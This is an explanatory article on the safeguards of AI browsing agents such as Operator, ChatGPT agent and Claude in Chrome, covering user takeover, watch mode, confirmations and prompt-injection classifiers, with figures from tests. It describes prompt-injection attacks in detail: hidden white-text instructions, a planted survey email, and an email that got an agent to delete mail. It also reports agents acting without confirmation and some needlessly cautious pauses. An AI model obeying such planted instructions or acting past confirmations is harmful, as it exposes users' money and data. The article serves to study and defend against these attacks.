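# Safeguards for AI browsing agents: user takeover, password protection and classifiers for risky pages and forms

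## How a browsing agent works and where it can go wrong

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user, reading pages and choosing what to click, what to type and where to navigate. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2025. Since then, OpenAI has given ChatGPT a cloud browser, Anthropic has released Claude as a Chrome extension, and Google, Perplexity and the open-source project Browser Use have also built agents. People use them to compare flights, book appointments and fill in forms, often inside their own accounts. An agent that makes a mistake there, or is misled by a web page, can spend the user's money or give away private data. Developers have therefore built safeguards around the model. Some put a person in charge of risky steps, some hide passwords from the model, and a growing share use other software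 to do the checking.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces only text. The program code around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions in a browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. A screenshot is added to the model's context, the text and images it works from. The model then reasons about the next step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and outputs a command to click, scroll or type.

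OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop from the harness's side. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The program runs them in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. OpenAI's earlier version allowed only one action per round, while the newer one allows several. This saves time, but the model can choose several clicks based on one screenshot.

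Some agents read the page's structure instead of a screenshot. Playwright, a tool that controls browsers with code, gives an example in the *Snapshots* page of its documentation. A text box on a to-do list becomes one line with its label and the reference "e5", and the model types into the box by naming that reference. Other agents use both the structure and a screenshot.

Each view has its own risks. A screenshot captures everything visible in the tab, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that all of it becomes part of the conversation. A text view can include words that aren't visible on the screen, and it can also leave out parts of the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that a form's hidden fields are missing from the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers, yet the browser submits those fields with the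 rest of the form.

A page can change while the model works out its next move, which can take several seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes home page, where an advert that loads late can cover the spot the agent had chosen, so that the click opens the advert. A price can also change during the delay while the purchase button stays where it was. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents and found the weakness widespread. Their remedy records changes to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if a change could affect it. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

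### Remote and local browsers

How much harm a wrong click can do depends on what the browser can reach. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer, so a task continues even if the user shuts their laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it keeps its own cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser) and does not use the tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. Such an agent starts without access to any of the user's accounts, but it gains access with each sign-in, which lasts into later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

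An agent that runs in the user's own browser can open any site where the user is already signed in. Anthropic explains that this applies to Claude when it works through the Chrome extension, because it shares the browser's login state. Claude stops and asks for help when it meets a login page, but it won't meet one at a site where the user is still signed in, such as a mailbox. Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

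Some products fall between these two cases. OpenAI notes that the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser does not use the person's Chrome profile. Atlas was a full browser that OpenAI scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, people could let the agent use their existing logins or have it work in a logged-out mode that ignored existing cookies. The accounts a browser can already open are therefore a better guide to the danger than the location of the computer.

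### Passwords and signed-in sessions

A password proves at login that the person may use the account. To avoid asking for it again on every page, the site then issues a second secret, which the browser sends with each later request. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires this secret to be at least 64 bits long and lists cookies as the most common way to carry it. The user has a signed-in session for as long as the site accepts the secret. The session ends at logout, after a fixed time, or after a period of inactivity. Activity resets the inactivity timer, so an agent working in the account also keeps the session from timing out this way.

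Someone who controls a logged-in session doesn't need the password. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that copies session cookies from a victim's computer so that criminals can get into the accounts from elsewhere. Google's defense, now in Chrome for Windows, ties the session to a key that cannot leave the victim's machine, so a stolen cookie soon expires.

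That stops a thief on another computer, but it does little to stop an agent that a web page has misled, because the agent is already using the genuine session in the right browser on the right machine. Hiding the password from the model has the same limit. After login, the model can still read the messages, change the delivery address and press the buttons available to a logged-in user, except where the site asks for the password again.

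### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text or images placed in content the agent reads, designed to make it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares it to phishing and describes an AI that finds a planted comment or review while researching a holiday. The planted text might steer the AI towards the wrong listing or try to get the user's card details from it. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to draft replies to emails. One email, from a supplier, contains an instruction to forward every message with the word "confidential" in it, written in white text on a white background that the user doesn't notice.

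Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a vulnerable site runs them. Programmers solved this by passing the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database treats it only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. The user's request and the page's text enter the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour the user's words, or wrap the page's text in warning tags. Both help, but neither creates a built-in boundary between instructions and data.

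David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. The advice that follows is to assume some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can then do.

The web makes the confusion worse, because a single page is usually the work of many parties. Browsers keep those parties apart by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port that browsers use to identify a website. Code from one origin may not read or act on another's content. Iqbal observes that once the harness has turned the page into text, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. Filters that strip dangerous code from users' posts do not help either, because a sentence in plain English contains no code to remove. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*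 (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes a working attack on Browser Use in which web content made the agent give up login credentials.

There is fairly direct evidence that many attacks succeed because the model reads all of a page's content together. Iqbal built a system that shows the model one page element at a time, so that an advert's text never reaches the decision about the checkout button, and ran it on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks. With a conventional planner, which sees the whole page, 73.1% of the attacks got through. Separating the elements reduced this to 12.8%, and those attacks could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The separation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The improvement came from the code around the model, which limited the decisions that planted text could influence, and not from a change in the model itself. However, Iqbal's design only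 works if the site itself is honest. In an earlier test that Iqbal cites, researchers asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop, and in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

### Three sources of risk

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety work before release, sorts these dangers by who or what is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, such as banned chemicals. The model may make a harmful mistake, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient, which was one of the errors OpenAI saw in testing. The website may also be hostile, as with the planted review.

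These categories overlap more than the list suggests. In an announcement published the same day, OpenAI classed attacks by websites as model mistakes, which is somewhat reasonable because a planted instruction has no effect until the model obeys it. This is also why safeguards against mistakes catch some hijacks. An agent that must ask before sending an email will do so whether a wrong address came from its own error or from an attacker. A detector of planted instructions doesn't catch ordinary mistakes, such as picking Thursday instead of Friday on an honest page. It may also miss attacks on a hostile page, since the one that Jiang and colleagues describe, changing a price between the agent's look and its click, involves no instructions.

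Refusals, blocked websites and enforcement against accounts are the main safeguards against harmful users. Takeover, password protection and checks on pages and forms are meant to protect the user from the other two sources of harm.

### An example: booking a train ticket

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a single train ticket from Leeds to Edinburgh on Friday morning, for under £60, through the user's account on a ticket site. The agent finds a train at £52 and opens a page about the service, with travellers' reviews. One review praises the quiet coach, but below the praise an attacker has written, in white text on a white background, that AI assistants must first verify the passenger by entering a name, date of birth and card number at a linked address, which the attacker owns.

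A page classifier, a model that scans what the agent reads for suspected prompt injection, is the first safeguard that could catch this. If it misses the sentence and the agent follows the instruction, the agent will propose opening the link. An action classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request before it runs, and a request for a train ticket gives no reason to visit an unknown site. Anthropic uses both kinds of classifier in Claude's Chrome extension. A limit on the origins the agent may visit could also block the link, without analyzing the wording. If the agent reaches the attacker's page anyway, a form rule can still stop it from filling in the form. This rule is a fixed check on the form's fields, the source of the values and the destination.

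Back on the ticket site, the agent reaches the login page, where the user can take over and operate the agent's browser by hand while the agent pauses. In ChatGPT agent, a successor to Operator, OpenAI captures no screenshots during a takeover, so the password stays out of the model's context. A password manager that fills the field directly also keeps the password out of the context. If the site emails a login code and the agent has to open the mailbox, OpenAI's watch mode would apply, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user is inactive or leaves the page. If the agent works in the user's own browser, the user may already be logged in, in which case the login page doesn't appear and its safeguards aren't used.

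The passenger form requires a date of birth and a phone number. A form rule can check that these are the user's own details and that they are going to the ticket site. The agent can also stop here for a confirmation, where it asks the user to approve a specific action. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask before it types sensitive data, because typing the data into a form already counts as sending it. Code on the page can read a field before anyone presses "submit". The user can give this approval in the original request if it names the data and how it will be used.

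The agent finally reaches the payment page. Under OpenAI's guidance, the user's request to use the ticket account was enough permission to log in, but the agent needs a fresh confirmation before it pays. A useful confirmation would show the train, date and price, since the agent may have got these wrong. Nothing in the review counts as permission to log in or pay, however official it sounds. The session stays signed in after the booking, so the agent still has access to the saved card when it reads the next page.

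### Measuring the safeguards

Recall is the share of real cases that a safeguard catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

A page classifier might scan 1,000 review pages, 10 of which contain hidden instructions, and flag 9 of those 10 along with 11 of the 990 harmless pages. Its recall would be 90% and its false positive rate about 1.1%, but its precision would be only 45% (9 of 20), so more than half of its interruptions would be unnecessary. If the agent obeyed the instructions on the one page the classifier missed, the attack success rate would be 10%; if it ignored them, the rate would be zero.

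Precision falls further when attacks are rarer, as they presumably are on the ordinary web, so a test set full of attacks will overstate it. A count of false alarms in normal use is therefore a useful addition, such as the 46 in 13,704 harmless screens that OpenAI reported for Operator. An attack success rate is likewise hard to interpret without knowing the test set and the number of tries. Anthropic let its automated attacker adapt and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment, which is a harder test than a single try with a fixed text. It still described a success rate of 1% as a meaningful risk.

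## January to July 2025: takeover, pauses and confirmations

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 with safeguards that relied heavily on the user. Operator handed the browser to the user for passwords and payment details, paused on some sites when nobody seemed to be watching, and asked before it bought or sent anything. It declined a few kinds of task, such as bank transfers. OpenAI kept these safeguards, with some changes, when it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

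### How takeover works

The user can press a button to take over at any point, and the agent can stop and ask the user to take over. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained Operator to ask when a task requires a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep out bots. Operator also gave the browser back to the user when it got stuck, which Futurism reported still happened often.

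As OpenAI describes it, the request comes from the model's training and instructions, not from a lock on the password field. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) published some of those instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under one of them, the user must take over for CAPTCHAs and "I'm not a robot" boxes. Willison was amused that OpenAI tried to stop the model from solving CAPTCHAs by telling it not to.

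Login safeguards can also be too cautious. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked ChatGPT agent to order groceries from the supermarket chain Harris Teeter, a precaution blocked the order. The reporter replied "let me log into the Harris Teeter website", and the login page loaded. The reporter then typed the password, and the agent ordered the food.

During a takeover, the user types directly into the site's page through the remote browser. *Introducing Operator* (2025), GoTranscript's transcript of OpenAI's launch livestream, includes an example in which Operator found seats for a basketball game and stopped at the login. The presenter took control, signed in with a code sent by email, and then decided to finish the purchase by hand instead of giving the browser back. Operator couldn't see what the presenter did during the takeover.

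Besides stopping the screenshots, OpenAI promised at Operator's launch not to collect what the user enters during a takeover. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) adds that ChatGPT doesn't store this data either, because the model doesn't need it and "it's safer if it never sees it". The browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the password still passes through them and the user has to trust the company with it.

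The promise covers only what the user enters by hand. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, screenshots from the rest of the task stay with the conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors may look at them, for instance to investigate abuse. The compliance log for companies contains the conversation but none of the agent's individual actions, so an administrator can't use it to find out what the agent clicked.

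When the user hands the browser back, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, without having seen what the user did. In the livestream, the presenter took over a grocery order to add more eggs, then typed a message explaining the change and telling Operator to place the order. The presenter said the message was optional, because Operator can look at a screenshot and guess what changed. Guessing may be good enough when the change is visible on the page, like the extra eggs in the basket, but it is less likely to work for a change the page doesn't show, such as a new delivery address. OpenAI also warns that resuming sometimes fails, in which case the agent may have to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again.

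The agent's first screenshot after a takeover captures whatever is on the page. Most password fields show dots, but card numbers often stay readable, so a user who types one and hands back control before submitting the form could still expose it to the model.

Because the user stays logged in after the takeover ends, OpenAI provides a one-click control that deletes browsing data and logs out of every site. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) went further, advising people to start a fresh session for each task, supply payment details only at checkout, and wipe the session straight afterwards. This limits what a misled agent can reach, but users have to log in again every time.

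### The same handover in developer tools

Developers who build their own agents can now get this handover as a ready-made feature. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, rents out remote browsers, and Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes how a person can step into one:

1. The developer's script reaches a page that it can't or shouldn't handle, such as a login with a second factor.
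2. The script requests a Live View link, which opens the running browser tab on another person's screen, and sends it to that person by email or chat.
3. It issues a handoff command with a short instruction, such as a request to log in to GitHub, and waits.
4. The person does the work in the live browser and selects "Done" or "Failed".
5. Cloudflare notifies the script, which resumes with the knowledge of whether the step succeeded.

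Developers can set a time limit of up to 30 minutes for the handoff; without one, it can last indefinitely. The link expires separately, after five minutes by default and an hour at most. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link lasts five minutes and the handoff ten, so a person who reads the message late could find that the link has expired while the script is still waiting.

A click on "Done" shows only that the person says the step worked. Cloudflare also describes a version in which the script checks whether someone has logged in. Every GitHub page has a hidden username field that stays empty until login, and the script waits for it to fill. This is better evidence of a login than a click, but the developer has to find a similar sign on each site.

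Cloudflare's guide suggests the handoff for credentials that a developer doesn't want to give to the script, but it includes no promise about screenshots like OpenAI's. The script pauses because the developer wrote it to wait. If another part of the program keeps taking screenshots for the model, the developer has to turn that off too.

### Watch mode

Takeover applies when the user has something to type. In a mailbox, much of the danger comes from what the agent does the rest of the time, such as sending private information to the wrong person. To address this, OpenAI gave Operator a watch mode for email and financial services, which automatically paused the agent when the user was absent or inactive. On Gmail, a notice explained that the site handles sensitive data and suggested enlarging the browser view. The user could then choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

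ChatGPT agent applied the rule for longer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. This is sensible because an agent that has read a mailbox still has the contents in its context when it moves to another site. OpenAI kept a form of the rule in its Atlas browser, where the agent paused on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

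The software can detect only whether the user is present, so someone who moves the mouse now and then while talking on the phone would presumably pass. Even an attentive user has to notice a wrong click before the agent makes the next one. OpenAI published test figures for refusals and confirmations but none for watch mode, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes watch mode prevented.

### Refusing high-risk tasks

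OpenAI judged some tasks too risky even with a person watching. Operator was supposed to decline banking transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application. Unlike refusals to buy drugs or weapons, these refusals protect the user from the model's own errors, and the request itself may be legitimate.

Operator refused these tasks with a recall of 94%, so about one in 17 got through. OpenAI generated the test set synthetically, so it may not closely resemble what people really ask for. Unlike the other safeguards, a refusal works even if the user isn't paying attention, but users who want help with their banking don't get any.

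### Confirmations and Operator's error tests

Most tasks are neither harmless nor forbidden, and OpenAI relied on confirmations for these. It sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo that harm. For example, the agent needs the user's approval to buy shoes but not to search for them.

The instructions that Willison published listed the final steps that required the user's approval: purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. Intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, did not require approval. The model also had to confirm before following any instructions it found in emails or on websites.

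To find out how often the model made mistakes, OpenAI first ran it without these safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which the model wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
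- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

These rates are rough because they come from only 100 tasks. Five serious errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The mix of tasks also reflected OpenAI's forecast of how people would use the product, made before the public had used it.

OpenAI then tested whether the finished model asked for confirmation when its policy required it. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, average recall was 92%. The company concluded that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%.

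OpenAI did not publish the calculation behind that figure. The reduction from confirmations depends on how often users spot the errors they are asked to confirm. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and makes 50 serious errors, the rate in OpenAI's first test. If it asks for confirmation in 92% of those cases, the user has a chance to stop 46 errors, and the other four go through without a request. Spotting all 46 would reduce serious errors by 92%, but spotting half of them would reduce errors by only 46%. Even if the agent always asked, a user who spotted half the errors would let 25 through. To reach a 90% reduction by confirmations alone, the user would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked to confirm. OpenAI did not report any test of whether users catch that many.

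The five serious errors suggest that some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. A wrong email address is visible to anyone who reads it. A wrong dish is fairly easy to find in a short order. A wrong date on a medication reminder is harder to spot, since the user may have asked for the reminder because they don't keep track of the dates. To check a bulk removal of labels, the user might have to look through the selected messages one by one.

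The wording of the question also affects whether the user can spot a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator selects a set of Gmail notifications, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The user couldn't tell from that message if the selection was wrong and would have to check the browser. Similarly, if the question about the train booking left out the date, the user might not notice that the ticket was for Thursday.

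In another of OpenAI's examples, the company planted an email that instructed Operator to fill in a survey. OpenAI presents the result as a successful defense because Operator asked before opening the link. But the question repeated the attacker's story as fact, describing the message as an email from the user with a survey that the user had requested. A user would stop there if they remembered sending no such email, but might well click yes if they were skimming.

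Operator also sometimes asked for confirmation unnecessarily. In a first-hand account, Scrunch (2025) described using it to search for a car product on a site with a large red "Continue" button after a form. Operator paused for approval, although pressing the button only moved the search to its next step. The tester suspected that the button's design had triggered the pause. OpenAI's tests measured recall for confirmations, but not precision or the false positive rate. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but it would also train its user to approve without reading.

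In the example OpenAI published from its capability tests, the prompt for a computer-use task included the instruction "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation". That is reasonable for an automatic test, but OpenAI's success rates on such tasks are weak evidence of how well the agent works when a person approves its steps.

### What changed with ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a version of its reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) reran the original test and found that the new version asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, up from 92%, and in all financial transactions. Staff also reviewed nine scenarios in which the agent might leak private data and judged the remaining risk low.

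ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It had more ways to cause harm, because it combined Operator's browser with a faster text browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than with Operator, despite added safeguards. These included restricting the terminal's network access and switching off ChatGPT's memory so that a hostile page couldn't extract stored information.

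The main figures for the three models are as follows.

| Test | Operator, January | Operator with o3, May | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, as first reported | 92% | 94% | 91.0% |
| Confirmation recall, as reported in July | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Confirmation recall, financial transactions | not reported | 100% | 100.0% |
| Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks, as reported in July | 92% | 98% | 89.0% |

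Overall recall barely changed in six months. OpenAI called the 91.0% an underestimate, saying that many apparent failures were due to limitations of the test.

The more useful addition was a separate score for critical actions, which measures only whether the agent asked for confirmation. In the test, ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction, every change to permissions (such as who may open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. An average of 91% could include failing to ask before one payment in ten, but these results suggest that the agent mostly failed to ask before less serious actions.

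Because ChatGPT agent could read a user's files and email, OpenAI also worried that it might type private information into a form without being told to. Testers manually tried eight tasks where this was especially likely, and in all eight the agent avoided accidentally sharing the data without the user's confirmation. Eight tests is a small sample, since an agent that failed one time in five would still pass all eight about 17% of the time.

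ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, down from 98% for the version of Operator it replaced. OpenAI gave no reason for the drop. If the agent accepts a transfer it should have refused, the next safeguard is the confirmation before the payment, which depends on the user.

### The objection that users will not watch

These safeguards assume that the user is paying attention, and OpenAI's own presentations gave reasons to doubt that. While Operator looked for a restaurant table in the launch livestream, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, remarked that in practice the user wouldn't have to watch and could do other things until Operator came back with a question. The presenters then had it work on basketball tickets, a tennis court, house cleaners and ten pizzas at the same time, in four browsers, which is too many for one person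 to follow closely.

ChatGPT agent worsened the problem because its tasks took longer. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page gave the usual duration as 5 to 30 minutes. In *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the team that built it, Casey Chu described a 28-minute run as part of a new way of working, in which people give the agent a task and then "step away". Chu also compared the view of the agent's computer to looking over a coworker's shoulder and taking over if necessary, which is hard to do after stepping away.

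Campaigners objected to the responsibility this put on users. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined OpenAI's claim that "you're always in control" and pointed out that the company left users to weigh the risks of giving the agent information. A year later, Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argued more broadly that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over it, and having time to intervene before a small error grows. Operator did fairly well on visibility and control, since users could see the browser and take it over. It did less well on time when users followed Altman's suggestion and went off to do something else.

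OpenAI's case for releasing the agents relied on layers of safeguards that "stack", each reducing the risk that the others leave, rather than on constant watching. If the user leaves while the agent is in a mailbox, watch mode stops the agent. On a shopping site, where watch mode may not apply, the agent still has to ask before it pays. It should refuse to make a bank transfer, and a separate monitor scans the screen for planted instructions. OpenAI called the confirmations, watch mode and refusals "speed bumps" for attackers.

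OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios of a kind that had worked on earlier versions. The attacks still succeeded against the final model in 23% of the scenarios, compared with 62% without protection. Staff who reviewed the results by hand found only one truly concerning case, which the monitor caught and watch mode also covered.

Layers multiply their protection only if they fail for different reasons, but several of these fail when the user stops paying attention. A tired user who approves everything weakens the confirmations, gets little protection from watch mode and may also dismiss the monitor's warnings, because the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user whether to continue. Only refusals and blocked websites do not depend on the user's attention. Evidence on approval fatigue that appeared in 2026 bears directly on how often people approve without reading.

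OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it would keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. It also said it might revisit watch mode as it improved its other safeguards.

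## January to December 2025: classifiers that scan web pages

A page classifier scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. Unlike takeover, watch mode and confirmations, it needs the user's attention only after an alarm, if at all. OpenAI shipped one with Operator in January 2025 and called it a prompt injection monitor. By the end of the year, Anthropic and Perplexity had their own classifiers, and Google had built one for Chrome. The companies also trained their agents' models to ignore planted instructions, and some of their tests show how much each approach contributed.

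### How a page classifier works

The most detailed public description comes from Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, a paper on the classifier of the same name that Perplexity released for browser agents. Their system works as follows:

1. Developers flag every tool that can return outside content, such as one that reads web pages, emails or calendar entries. A tool that only does calculations needs no flag.
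2. When a flagged tool returns something, the harness sends the raw text to the classifier, without any summary that an AI model has added.
3. If the text is too long, the harness cuts it into chunks, and the classifier checks them all at the same time.
4. The classifier gives a verdict on each chunk. One malicious chunk is enough to condemn the whole page.
5. The harness then replaces the page with a notice that explains what happened, so that the agent can change course and tell the user.

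The notice leaves out the attack itself because a model that tried to explain the attack to the user might obey it. The raw text matters because a summary could omit the planted sentence, and an attacker could write the page to make that happen.

Cutting long pages into chunks saves time, but every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm, and an attack split between two chunks might pass as harmless.

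A classifier also needs the same input as the agent. Operator worked from screenshots, so OpenAI gave the monitor the current screenshot. An agent that reads a page's code needs a classifier that reads the code too. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and about 70% of the planted instructions they found were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. A screenshot wouldn't show these instructions. BrowseSafe reads only text, so it can't detect an instruction inside an image.

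The need for speed limits the choice of model, since a complex task can involve dozens or even hundreds of checks. BrowseSafe takes less than a second and runs while the agent's model is planning its next step, which hides most of the delay. When Zhang and colleagues used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier instead, it took 23 to 36 seconds, which would add up to at least 19 minutes over 50 pages.

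The classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. One way to choose it is to run the classifier on harmless pages and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. The developer can then measure how many attacks score higher. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues reported results at a false positive rate of 1%, but they thought a system that recovers smoothly from alarms could accept 5% or even 10%.

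The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. Operator's monitor paused the agent so that the user could decide whether to continue, which interrupts users and relies on their judgement. Anthropic uses alarms to adjust Claude's behavior, in effect warning the model about the content. A mistaken warning does little harm, but the model that the attacker is trying to fool still makes the decision. BrowseSafe blocks the page, so the decision no longer depends on the model. In the train booking example, however, a false alarm on the page about the service would keep the agent from seeing the train details as well as the reviews.

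### Operator's monitor and its false alarms

OpenAI tuned Operator's monitor for high recall and tested it on 77 attacks from red-teaming, in which testers try to break the system. The monitor caught 76 of them (99%), missing only a borderline case that hadn't worked on Operator. Its precision was 90%, so it also raised about eight false alarms.

After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI gives this speed as a reason for running monitors alongside training. But the 99% applies to attacks that the developers had already seen and could correct for, so the 79% is probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform against new ones.

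In normal use, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false positive rate of 0.34%, or about one screen in 300. If every screen had the same independent chance of a false alarm, about 15% of 50-screen tasks would include at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on certain sites, so some users would see several and others none.

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common attacks are. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 attacks in a million screens and raise about 3,360 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms would be wrong. Half of its alarms would be right if about one screen in 300 contained an attack.

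Attacks on the public web seem far rarer than that. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from a public web archive, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 420 false alarms for every real one. If attacks were a hundred times as common, about four in five alarms would still be false.

The estimate is rough. Khodayari and colleagues searched for almost 4,000 known phrases and then reviewed the matches, so they would have missed attacks in unusual wording. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, such as mailboxes, where an attacker can write directly to a chosen victim. But many of the instructions they found weren't meant to steal anything. The most common one was for AI systems to return random numbers.

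Some false alarms come from pages that discuss attacks. When Google searched the same archive for typical attack phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A classifier has to distinguish such pages from ones that carry out an attack, and a user who reads about AI security would probably see more false alarms than most. Google also found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the attacks remained unsophisticated.

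One interruption every 300 screens is tolerable if the monitor occasionally protects a user's mailbox, but a user who has dismissed several false alarms is likely to dismiss a real warning too.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

A classifier leaves the agent's own model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model to ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task. This training doesn't lead to interruptions for the user, but the developer has to retrain the model to improve the defense.

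Instructions in the prompt alone reduced the model's susceptibility from 62% to 47% on the 31 attack scenarios that OpenAI used to test Operator. The further fall to 23% in the final model presumably came from training. OpenAI had picked scenarios that worked on older versions of the model, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

When OpenAI moved Operator to o3 in May, susceptibility fell again, to 20%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. OpenAI did not change the monitor and still called it the primary layer of defense.

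In July, OpenAI reported how often the ChatGPT agent model resisted attacks based on red-teamers' findings. The tests covered the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it.

| Attacks resisted in the visual browser | Operator, January | Operator with o3, May | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on the page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
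| Theft of data the agent has to fetch first | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at protecting data. In a third of the hardest cases, it failed to resist an attack that required it to fetch the data for the attacker. OpenAI did not explain the drop or give the number of cases. If each test had 100 cases, even the eight-point gap could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign of progress in preventing data theft between May and July, although ChatGPT agent could reach more of the user's data than Operator.

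ChatGPT agent resisted 99.5% of a set of synthetic attacks in its text browser. The lower scores in the table suggest that attacks found by human testers are harder to resist than synthetic ones, although the difference between the browsers may also have contributed.

OpenAI added several monitors and filters to ChatGPT agent but published no recall or false positive rate for them, so it is unclear how many of the data thefts they would have stopped.

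### Anthropic's tests of the model and its safeguards

Anthropic published figures for Claude with and without safeguards. It released the first in August 2025, when it gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension that let Claude act in their browsers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, run in an autonomous mode in which Claude acts without most of the usual approvals.

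The new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack, an email claiming to be from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking when the safeguards were off, but recognized the email as a likely phishing attempt when they were on.

Classifiers may have contributed little to this improvement. Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's general instructions and blocked whole categories of sites, such as financial services. It had only "begun to build and test" its more advanced classifiers, and it gave no separate figure for any of these measures.

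Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack. Some used places where a person would rarely look, such as hidden form fields, the web address or the title of a tab. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. Since Anthropic had designed some of the safeguards for these attacks, the result doesn't show how well Claude would resist new types.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and couldn't imagine releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection. The figure applies to deliberate attacks in a mode Anthropic didn't recommend, so the risk on an ordinary page was much lower. But at that rate, someone who planted attacks on many pages would have succeeded about once in every nine attempts.

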